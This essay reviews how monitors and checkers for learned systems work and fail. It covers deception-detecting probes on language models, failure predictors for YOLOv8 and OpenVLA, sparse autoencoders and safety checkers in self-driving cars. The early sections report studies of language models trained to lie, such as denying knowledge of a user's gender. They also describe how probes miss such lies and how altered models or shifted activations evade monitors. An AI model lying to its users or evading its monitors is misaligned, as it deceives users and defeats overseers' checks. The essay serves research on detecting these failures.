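Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens, although the probe judges each answer by the average score of its tokens. With the same weights and the threshold set as the original paper describes, the probe caught 73.2 per cent.

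Natarajan and colleagues tested the same kind of probe on ten collections of deceptive and honest answers from Google's Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUROC was 0.689. In one collection, where the model was pressured to contradict facts it had learned, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

They then trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, layers, factual statements and ways of combining tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6 per cent of the variation in the probes' accuracy, and no other factor explained more than 3 per cent. For the collection with the pressured answers, instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best probe for each collection after seeing the results would give an average AUROC of 0.797, compared with 0.721 for the best single probe.

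This looks like a shifted boundary, in which the probe's concept of deception differs from that of the people using it. "Deception" covers bluffing, concealment, flattery and plain lies, and a probe learns whichever of these its training examples contain. The activations contained more information than the general probe used. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes on part of each collection and tested them on the rest, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten collections. Some of this accuracy may come from quirks of each collection, such as the wording of its prompts, that would not help a probe elsewhere.

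To study lies learned in training, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, using two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One model behaves as if its user is a woman, and uses feminine word endings when it translates the user's sentences into French. When asked directly, it denies having any information about the user's gender. Its written reasoning shows that it does have this information, which is how they checked that the denial was a lie and not a reflex.

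Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing scores 0.5. On this measure, the probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method scored 0.85 when the base models were instructed to lie and 0.52 on versions of those models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues also built a new kind of probe, which uses the model's activations when it answers the question "did you lie?" This probe scored 0.81 and 0.65 on the same two tests. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

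Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for every model, so outdated probe weights can't explain the drop. The threshold explains part of it. The first probe's AUROC on the models trained to lie was 0.75, so its scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary harmless answers put most of both on the same side.

The two probes also failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues only instructed a model to hide what it knew about the user's gender, the first probe was still close to chance. It had been trained on statements of fact made under instructions to be honest or deceptive, and the concept it learned apparently didn't cover denials of one's own knowledge. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so its weaker result on the trained models probably comes from the models' training.

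Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, both probes were more accurate in more capable models at detecting lies the models were told to tell. This trend is encouraging, but nobody has yet shown whether it also holds for lies that a model learns in training.

### Probes that predict a network's own failures

A monitor for a car or robot can learn to predict when the network it guards will fail, rather than look for a named danger such as fog. The labels come from the network's performance, so the designer doesn't need to list the conditions that cause trouble.

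In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built such a monitor for YOLOv8, a widely used object detector. They labelled each training image by whether YOLOv8 had missed at least one person in it. The monitor combines YOLOv8's activations with those of DINO, a general vision network trained on unlabelled images. It converts each network's activations into a list of 64 numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. If the angle is more than about 33 degrees, the monitor rejects the image as unsafe.

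YOLOv8 found 64.3 per cent of the people in ordinary photographs. In the images the monitor accepted, with its threshold set for 5 per cent false alarms, YOLOv8 found 84.5 per cent. Zimmermann and colleagues also tried three methods that flag images unlike the training data, but these raised the figure only to about 65 per cent. Unfamiliar images were a poor predictor of missed people, because YOLOv8 often missed people in ordinary photographs.

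The monitor did not transfer well to unfamiliar kinds of image. Across six of them, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos, keeping only the images the monitor accepted as safe raised the average share of people YOLOv8 found only from 29.1 to 34.2 per cent. For photographs taken in rain, snow or fog, which matter most for a car, the share rose from 66.1 to 71.4 per cent.

The monitor also only rejects the image and doesn't find the people the model missed, so a car would need a safe response, such as slowing down. It has to run DINO as well, so it lacks a probe's main advantage of using activations the model has already computed.

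Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, applied an ordinary linear probe to OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. In simulation, OpenVLA completed 57 of 100 tasks with a clear view and 17 of 100 with a black rectangle covering part of the image. They trained the probe to recognise activations from the last 20 steps before a failure.

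Within the failed runs, the probe separated the last 15 steps from earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.972. A comparison check that used only the robot's outputs did no better than chance. It measured how much the robot's proposed movement changed when the image was shifted slightly.

The AUROC of 0.972 is much weaker evidence than it appears. The test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training runs, so the probe may have recognised familiar situations. When the software recorded no specific mistake, it counted the end of the time limit as the moment of failure, and a probe could do well on those runs just by detecting that a lot of time had passed. When Mahato and Ren shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it, the AUROC fell to 0.689.

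The probe also raised an average of 3.3 warnings per run when the view was clear. The robot often fails even then, so some of these warnings may have been justified. But an operator who received three warnings per task would soon ignore them. Mahato and Ren say their result separates failures in hindsight but does not predict them.

### Which mismatches a probe leaves in place

People choose the labels used to train a probe, whether these are concepts or a definition of failure, so a probe can lack a concept just as a written rule can. A probe trained to detect cyberattacks can't be expected to detect fraud. If a child mentions an injury while asking a chatbot for homework help, the chatbot's activations may well differ from those for an ordinary message, but the difference helps protect her only if someone has trained a probe to detect it. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this risk of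 blind spots, which arises because designers must decide in advance what to monitor and collect examples of it.

Probes make it easier to cover more concepts. Once an operator has labelled examples, a second or a hundredth probe adds almost no compute to running the model, whereas another text classifier can add a lot. But false alarms accumulate as probes are added. If 100 probes each wrongly flagged a different 0.1 per cent of harmless exchanges, together they would flag 10 per cent of them.

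A probe's boundaries also depend on the source of its training labels. McKenzie and colleagues' probe learned "high-stakes" as GPT-4o labeled it, although their checks found that people largely agreed with those labels. In Cunningham and colleagues' experiments, the probe learned from a text classifier's scores. If that classifier was too lenient about some topic, the probe would tend to learn the same leniency, even though it works from activations.

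Monitors that read activations also can't eliminate errors caused by missing information. A language model's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, so a probe can't identify who is typing any better than a text classifier can. Activations can help when the danger comes from the model itself. For example, two models may both deny knowing a user's gender when only one is lying, and a checker that reads only the denial can't distinguish them.

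A probe can also pick up a feature that merely accompanies the concept. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency". Such a feature can be enough for a monitor as long as it keeps accompanying the concept, just as a smoke detector is useful as long as fires produce smoke.

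The feature a monitor reads may not track the model's behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, deleting features that mattered to both the truth probe and the model's answers changed more answers than deleting features that mattered mainly to the probe. But deleting the first group moved the probe's reading by only 5 per cent, while deleting the second moved it by 24 per cent.

A monitor based on this probe could therefore react strongly to changes that hardly affect the answers and only weakly to changes that do. The experiment covers one probe on one model, and some of the difference is unsurprising because the researchers chose the first group of features partly because the answers were sensitive to them. Still, the probe's readings gave little warning of the changes that most affected the answers.

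### Can a network's features be found without labels?

If the main weakness of probes is that people must name the concept first, an obvious remedy is to let an algorithm find the concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to do this. It turns the activations h into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the activations from those features. In a common version, training minimises

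$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |f_i|$$

where ĥ is the rebuilt list and λ sets how strongly the training discourages active features. Nobody supplies labels. People examine the inputs that activate a feature most and try to give it a name afterwards. In principle, they could discover a danger that was on nobody's list.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features make better probes. They chose four situations in which ready-made concepts ought to help most: few training examples, very few examples of one class, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. The sparse autoencoders did not consistently improve on simpler probes. Simpler methods also achieved similar results in finding misleading correlations and badly labelled data, two uses for which sparse autoencoders had seemed promising.

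This is strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect concepts that people have already named. It is weaker evidence about using them to find concepts that nobody has named, because every task in such a comparison needs labels to score the answers. Kantamneni and colleagues leave open whether sparse autoencoders are useful for other purposes.

Discovering dangerous features with a sparse autoencoder is also difficult. If the autoencoder has 16,000 features, a safety team has to examine all of them and recognise that one is dangerous. The autoencoder can also miss features. The one used in *Decodability is Not Causality* had a normalised squared error of 0.21, so its reconstruction left out roughly a fifth of the signal. A team that monitored only the autoencoder's features would not see a dangerous feature in the missing part.

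### What happens when the model changes

An output checker can remain valid when a company retrains its model, at least if its rule covers the danger directly. Retraining can invalidate a probe, because its weights refer to particular activations in a particular network. If someone swapped the first and second activations in a layer, along with all their connections, the network would behave exactly as before. But a probe with weights (1.5, −0.5) would apply each weight to the wrong activation, and its score in the earlier example would fall from 0.82 to 0.01.

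Ordinary retraining changes a network less neatly, and an old probe may keep working for a while. The only way to know is to test it on new labelled examples. Training a new probe takes little compute, but collecting those examples may take a lot of work, particularly if the model now fails in ways nobody has seen. Retraining YOLOv8 would also change the correct labels for a failure predictor such as Zimmermann and colleagues', because YOLOv8 would then get different images wrong.

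A probe can also appear to work perfectly on a changed model and still miss what an auditor wants to know. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) altered three small open language models. The altered versions refused direct harmful requests at least as reliably as the originals. A probe trained on the originals to distinguish refusals from harmful answers had an AUROC of about 1 on both the original and altered models, and its average scores were nearly the same.

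Jiang and colleagues then changed the models' activations. Small, targeted changes made the altered models give harmful answers to between 54 and 86 per cent of prompts, compared with 3 to 48 per cent for the originals. Random changes of the same size produced harmful answers to at most 12 per cent. The altered models were much closer to harmful behaviour than the originals, but neither their answers nor the probe had shown this.

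The probe's reading was correct, since the altered models were refusing. But it measured only their current behavior, and an auditor also needs to know how easily that behavior could be changed. The result therefore applies mainly to tests before a model's release, not to monitors that watch for harmful answers during use. Jiang and colleagues also built their models specifically to show that this gap can exist. When they ran the same tests on four ordinary released models with safety training, none showed a large effect, though one gave way to targeted changes somewhat more often than to random ones.

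An attacker or a training process can also shift activations in ways that evade a probe, so the probe's accuracy on ordinary traffic does not establish how it will perform in those cases.

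## Should a checker share its concepts with the policy or stay independent?

A designer can reduce concept mismatch by giving the checker the policy's own description of the scene. Many driving models produce a list of detected objects, a map of the lanes and a planned path, and a checker can apply its rules to these. A checker that does this will seldom brake for an obstacle that the policy has already planned a way around. But if the policy fails to detect a pedestrian, the checker will too. A checker with its own sensors and software may still detect the pedestrian, but it has less information about what the policy will do next, so it may brake needlessly.

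### What a shared blind spot costs

A *common-cause failure* is a single fault that disables both the policy and its checker. Fog might hide a pedestrian from both, or both might rely on the same faulty perception network.

Suppose a policy misses 100 obstacles per million encounters, and an independent checker misses 1 per cent of those. Both then miss the same obstacle about once per million encounters. Now suppose that a tenth of the policy's misses have a cause that also makes the checker miss the obstacle. Both miss those 10, and the checker misses 1 per cent of the other 90, so joint failures rise from 1 to 10.9 per million.

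In general, if the policy misses a share p of obstacles, a share β of those misses blinds both, and the checker misses a share m of the rest, the rate of joint failures is

$$p\,[\beta+(1-\beta)\,m]$$

The table gives this rate per million encounters for the same policy with two different checkers:

| Policy misses that blind both (β) | Checker misses 1% of the rest | Checker misses 0.1% of the rest |
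|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| 100% | 100 | 100 |

When β is 10 per cent, making the checker ten times better at everything else prevents less than one further failure per million, while reducing β to 1 per cent prevents about nine.

The checker in the last row gets its obstacles only from the policy's list, so it can catch a bad plan but not a missed obstacle. TransFuser++, for example, detected a vehicle on a blocked road and planned to drive at full speed anyway. Suppose a policy causes 500 dangers per million encounters, of which 100 are missed obstacles and 400 are bad plans around obstacles it has detected. A checker that shares the policy's detections and stops every bad plan leaves 100 dangers. An independent checker that overlooks a fifth of all obstacles also leaves 100, so in this example it is safer than the sharing checker only if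 it overlooks less than a fifth.

### A guard that reads the driving model's outputs

The guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built for a later version of TransFuser uses the model's object detections, scene map and planned path, along with radar data that the model also uses. Its five rules cover collisions on the planned path, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering at speed.

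Patiño Idarraga and colleagues check for obstacles only near the planned path, because checking a fixed box in front of the car would cause needless braking for parked cars at the kerb and oncoming traffic on bends.

The guard checks for collisions through a camera channel and a radar channel. It calculates a limit on the throttle and brakes from each and applies the stricter one. In one test, the model drove towards a wall painted to look like open road, and only the radar channel reacted. The model and the guard share the radar, so a broken sensor could still affect both.

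The earlier result of 15 per cent more successes came from unfamiliar routes. The full comparison includes the familiar versions of the same routes, where the guard slightly reduced performance:

| Measure (out of 100) | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.3 | 92.3 | 70.7 | 81.3 |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

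Pedestrian collisions fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent of routes, collisions with fixed objects from 15.0 to 7.7 per cent, and collisions with vehicles from 4.7 to 3.3 per cent. But the share of routes on which the car drove too slowly rose from 72.3 to 92.0 per cent, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. The driving score penalises both collisions and delays, so it barely changed on unfamiliar routes.

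The guard lowered the success rate from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent on Bench2Drive, a set of scenarios the model handles well. The failure rate rose about fivefold, although the added failures may be delays rather than crashes. Such a guard is most useful when the policy often meets situations it handles badly.

The gain on unfamiliar routes is probably real, since each figure comes from three runs of 100 routes. However, the results without the guard come from a public leaderboard, so differences in how the two teams ran the tests may have contributed to the gain. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues report no test of the guard without its radar channel, so we can't tell how much of the benefit comes from enforcing rules on the model's own detections and how much comes from having a second way to detect obstacles.

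When the model planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard could only stop the car and wait, because it can reject a plan but has no planner to find a better one.

### Which outputs can a checker borrow safely?

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) examines which of a policy's outputs a checker can use without losing its guarantee. It extends the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple, verified backup.

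Their starting point is an earlier design called Perception Simplex, which has an independent obstacle detector. A conventional program groups lidar points by their geometry, without needing to recognise what the object is. Its designers proved that it detects any obstacle at distance x whose height y satisfies

$$y\ge kx+b$$

where k and b depend on the sensor and the program's settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The program is then certain to detect a 70 cm obstacle at 50 metres. A car that brakes at 4 m/s² can stop within that distance from 20 m/s, if we ignore the delay before it brakes, so the detector's range also sets a safe maximum speed.

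Because this detector has no concept of a lane, it stops the car for some obstacles that are near the car's path but not in it. To avoid this, Bansal and colleagues let the detector use the driving model's lane detection. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the throttle for one in the next lane and ignores those further away.

Bansal and colleagues decide which outputs the checker may use by drawing the software as a network of components, with an arrow from each component to those that depend on it. The checker may use an output if no chain of arrows connects it with the model's obstacle detector in either direction. For example, it may use lane detection if neither function uses the other's result. It may not use anything that feeds the obstacle detector, such as image preparation software, because one fault there could disable both detectors. Bansal and colleagues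 also exclude outputs computed from the detector's results, such as the planned path, because their proof does not cover the loop this would create. The proof would therefore not apply to Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard, which relies on the planned path.

The proof guarantees safety when the model misses a stationary obstacle but detects the lanes correctly. If both functions fail, the shared design is riskier than the independent one. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error causes an accident by itself, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle would cause one without a checker, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the checker. The probability of an accident is

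$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{independent checker:}\quad & f_1\\
\text{checker using lane detection:}\quad & f_1+f_2f_3-f_1f_2f_3\\
\text{no checker:}\quad & f_1+f_2-f_1f_2
\end{aligned}
$$

With f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.9 and f₃ = 0.5, these come to 20, 56 and 92 per cent. Bansal and colleagues accept the added risk because a car needs correct lane detection to drive safely anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But a brief lane error beside a parked lorry, which might be harmless by itself, could cause a crash if it also made the checker ease off the throttle instead of braking.

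How much this matters depends on how often lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Bansal and colleagues call the two independent because neither uses the other's output, but they could still fail together. In their tests, both come from TransFuser++, a single network that processes camera and lidar data. A fault in the layers they share could make the network miss an obstacle and also misplace the lane, and the checker would then use the misplaced lane. The rule against using anything upstream of the obstacle detector exists to prevent this.

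Bansal and colleagues tested the design in the CARLA simulator with one parked obstacle, no traffic and clear weather. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with the obstacle present. Each design had ten runs in each experiment:

| Design | Obstacle in lane: crashes | Obstacle in next lane: crashes | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed |
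|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Independent checker | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Checker using lane detection | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Both checkers prevented every crash into the obstacle in the car's lane. When the obstacle was in the next lane, the independent checker stopped the car needlessly in nine runs, and lane detection reduced this to three. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference. The completed runs took about 15 seconds with either checker and 10.5 seconds without one.

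These runs measure what the checker gains by sharing but not what it loses. The replay simulated a failure of obstacle detection while lane detection kept working, and Bansal and colleagues assumed that the lane estimates were correct, so common-cause failures could not occur. A test in which heavy rain degraded the sensor data for the whole network could have produced them.

Information can also pass from the checker to the policy. When the checker rejects a plan, it can send the obstacle's position to the policy, which then makes a new plan. The checker tests that plan too, and brakes if it fails. The guarantee still holds because the checker tests every plan before the vehicle carries it out.

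TransFuser++ can't accept such constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested this link with a different planner in the nuPlan simulator. They report that the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane, but they report no runs of the same planner without the link, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The link helped only when the planner began to change lanes before the car entered the checker's braking zone. If a car's first plan leads into the oncoming lane, making a second plan could be better than stopping and waiting.

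### What Waymo and Nvidia disclose

Waymo's published descriptions contain elements of both approaches. In December 2025, Waymo wrote that its driving model supplies explicit objects for validation, as well as "signals for trajectory validation" from the part that generates paths. In August 2026, it called the validation layer "separate" and "independent".

These statements are compatible if the layer is a separate program that receives some of its information from the driving model. Waymo has not said whether the layer also has its own perception, whether it was trained on the same data, or how often it blocks a path. The layer can't catch objects the driving model misses if it gets all its objects from that model, but it may catch most of them if it processes the lidar data separately. Outsiders therefore can't tell, even from the recalls over closed lanes, which row of the common-cause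 table is closest to Waymo's cars.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. His claim supports having a checker, but is not evidence about how independent it must be. Axios notes that the standards Waymo recommends favour Waymo, which has a head start.

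Waymo shares concepts during development too. It uses the same foundation model to build the driver, the simulator that tests it and the "Critic" that looks for bad driving, so improvements to one are available to the others. The shared model could also be a common cause of failure, because a hazard it represents poorly might be rare in the simulations and hard for the Critic to recognise. Feedback from passengers and local communities, which Waymo also uses, doesn't have this weakness.

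Nvidia describes a "safety-certified perception and planning stack" that runs beside an end-to-end AI stack. Each stack is a full set of software that turns sensor data into driving commands. Kani says the arrangement provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. One stack can therefore detect an obstacle that the other misses.

Nvidia's accounts differ on how the car chooses between the end-to-end and classical stacks. In a diagram from Nvidia (2025), the car follows the end-to-end plan if it passes validation and a fallback plan otherwise. In a talk transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, describes an evaluator that hands control to the classical stack when confidence that the AI can handle a situation is too low. Ralf Herrtwich, a senior director of automotive software at Nvidia, describes a more direct check in an interview with the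 trade publication DVN (2026). The classical stack receives paths that it would never have planned itself and checks whether each is safe.

A confidence test and a path check would miss different failures. A model that mistakes a painted wall for open road may be highly confident, so a confidence test could leave it in control. A path check could stop the car if the classical stack detected the wall. The car may use both methods, but Nvidia hasn't explained how they work together.

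Herrtwich assumes that the classical stack filters out perhaps 2 per cent of the AI's proposals, and expects this to fall to 0.2 per cent after a few more versions. These rates don't measure safety, because the stack may reject some safe manoeuvres and accept some dangerous ones. The intervention rate and coverage can also fall together, as they did in Terrosi and colleagues' experiment.

Nvidia has not published how many dangerous plans get past the classical stack, or how much training data the two stacks share. Its *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* promises "independent safety checks" but doesn't define independence. The company has also begun to share some of the policy's reasoning. One of its newer driving models, Alpamayo 2 Super, writes out reasons for each decision, and Nvidia says these also feed into its safety validation. They could help engineers tell whether a failure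 began in perception or planning, but they can't alert a checker to a pedestrian they don't mention.

### Making the policy decide through named concepts

A designer can also make the policy use the checker's concepts by building it as a *concept bottleneck model*, which has two parts. The first predicts named concepts from the input, and the second decides using those predictions alone. In a car, the first part might predict "vehicle ahead", "vehicle in our lane" and "lane closed", and the second would use those values to decide whether to brake.

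Koh and colleagues set out the modern form of the concept bottleneck model in 2020. The first part of the model predicts concepts, and the second uses them to decide. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes three ways to train it. Engineers can train the parts separately, with the second learning from the correct concept labels. They can train the first part and then train the second on its predictions. Or they can train both at once, which encourages the first part to produce whatever values help the second decide.

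A working bottleneck would remove much of the mismatch between checker and policy, because the checker could read the same value for "lane closed" that the policy used. A person could also correct that value. For example, if a road authority reported a closure that the car had missed, the operator could change the value from "no" to "yes" and the policy would decide again.

The named values often carry other information. The first part usually produces a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Suppose every image in a training set contains a pedestrian, and in half of them the car must brake. The correct label is always "yes", so it gives no information about when to brake. But the network could learn to output 0.8 when the road is clear and 0.9 when the car must brake. A person would read both scores as "pedestrian present", while the second part of the network would use the difference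 to decide whether to brake.

Researchers call this *leakage*. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that a concept leaks information about the task when

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y)$$

Here I measures how much information one quantity gives about another, Cᵢ is the true concept, Ĉᵢ is the network's prediction of it, and Y is the correct decision. In the pedestrian example, the right-hand side is zero and the left-hand side is one bit, enough to answer the yes-or-no question of whether to brake.

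Correcting a leaky model's concepts can make its decisions less accurate. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested several models by replacing their predicted concepts with the true values. One of them, CT-CBM, became less accurate because the replacement erased extra information it had been using. An operator who corrected "lane closed" in such a model could not rely on a better decision.

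A low leakage score does not prove that a model uses its concepts, either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measured leakage about the task in four designs. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.052, and two more flexible designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts carry little extra information partly because its decision does not have to pass through them. Each design had only one training run, so the exact order of the other three is uncertain.

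Designers can reduce leakage by rounding each score to yes or no, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) finds that some can remain. Rounding also lowers accuracy. In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), models with yes-or-no concepts started out far less accurate than the paper's own method, which penalises extra information during training. They reached high accuracy only after the researchers corrected a large share of the concepts by hand.

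*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) explains that the chosen list of concepts limits how far any design can escape this trade-off. If a car's list contains lanes, gaps and speeds but not fire, a strict bottleneck forces the policy to treat a burning vehicle beside a clear lane like any other stopped vehicle. A checker with the same list would make the same mistake, so the missing concept would become a common-cause failure. A learned policy without the bottleneck might have responded to the flames.

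*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues instead that leaky models can remain accurate and correctable when the list of concepts is incomplete. The drawback for a safety checker is that nobody knows what the extra information is. A leaky policy might avoid the fire, but it might also depend on warning signs or some other cue that a rule about lanes doesn't cover.

Some models include what researchers call a bypass, an explicit, separate route that gives the second part information the named concepts don't capture. Waymo's driving model resembles this design because it combines learned vectors with explicit objects. The objects a checker reads therefore might not contain everything that influenced the planned path.

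Most published comparisons of concept bottleneck models involve classifying images, often of birds or other animals. They show that leakage is common and that strict bottlenecks can reduce accuracy, but not how large either problem would be in a driving policy.

### Which design suits which danger?

An independent checker is the better choice when a simple sensor can detect the danger and a false alarm does little harm. For a slow delivery robot, lidar can detect solid objects in its path without identifying them, and the robot can stop for a cardboard box without much harm. On a motorway, needless stops like the nine in Bansal and colleagues' experiment could be dangerous, so a checker there would benefit more from lane information.

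A checker written as a separate program is not necessarily independent of the policy. If two teams train networks on the same labelled images, both networks may miss people in wheelchairs because the data included few of them. Different sensors, training data and methods reduce β, but some causes of failure, such as thick fog, may affect every sensor to some degree.

The case for sharing is strongest when the danger comes from the policy's plan or internal state. A checker can tell that a car is about to turn across a cycle lane only by seeing the planned path. A probe for detecting lies has to read the chatbot's activations, because a lie and an honest mistake can use the same words. Sharing may also be the best option when no separate system can recognise the danger reliably. For example, a checker for closed lanes might have to use the driving model's reading of temporary signs if its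 own reading is much worse.

A concept bottleneck suits tasks in which people can list nearly everything relevant and need to correct individual decisions. A vehicle on fixed routes inside a warehouse fits this description better than a robotaxi does. Engineers could test whether the list is adequate by training an unrestricted policy on the same data. If that policy does much better, the list is probably missing something important. They would also have to test whether correcting the concepts improves the decisions.

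Designers can combine sharing with independence by letting the shared information add alarms but not cancel them. Suppose an independent detector misses 1 per cent of obstacles, and the checker also brakes for any obstacle on the policy's list. An error in the list can cause needless braking, but it can't hide an obstacle that the detector has found, so the checker still misses at most 1 per cent. If the policy's output can instead cancel an alarm, as lane detection does in Synergistic Simplex, its errors can cause accidents. In Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' guard, radar can add an obstacle that the model missed, but the planned path can also exclude one that the radar found.

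Cancelling alarms may still be worthwhile if needless braking causes more harm than the errors would. To judge this, engineers need to estimate β, which they can do by running the checker on recordings of the policy's failures. If the checker catches 300 in a row of the obstacles that the policy missed, they can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 1 per cent of such obstacles, including those that both miss for a common cause. A policy that misses one obstacle in 10,000 would need about three million encounters to produce 300 misses.

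Simulation can supply failures faster than road testing, provided engineers introduce faults early enough to reach both the policy and the checker. Deleting an obstacle from the policy's list leaves everything else intact, so the checker will probably appear to work well. Adding glare or rain to the simulated sensor data can affect both systems, as it could on the road.
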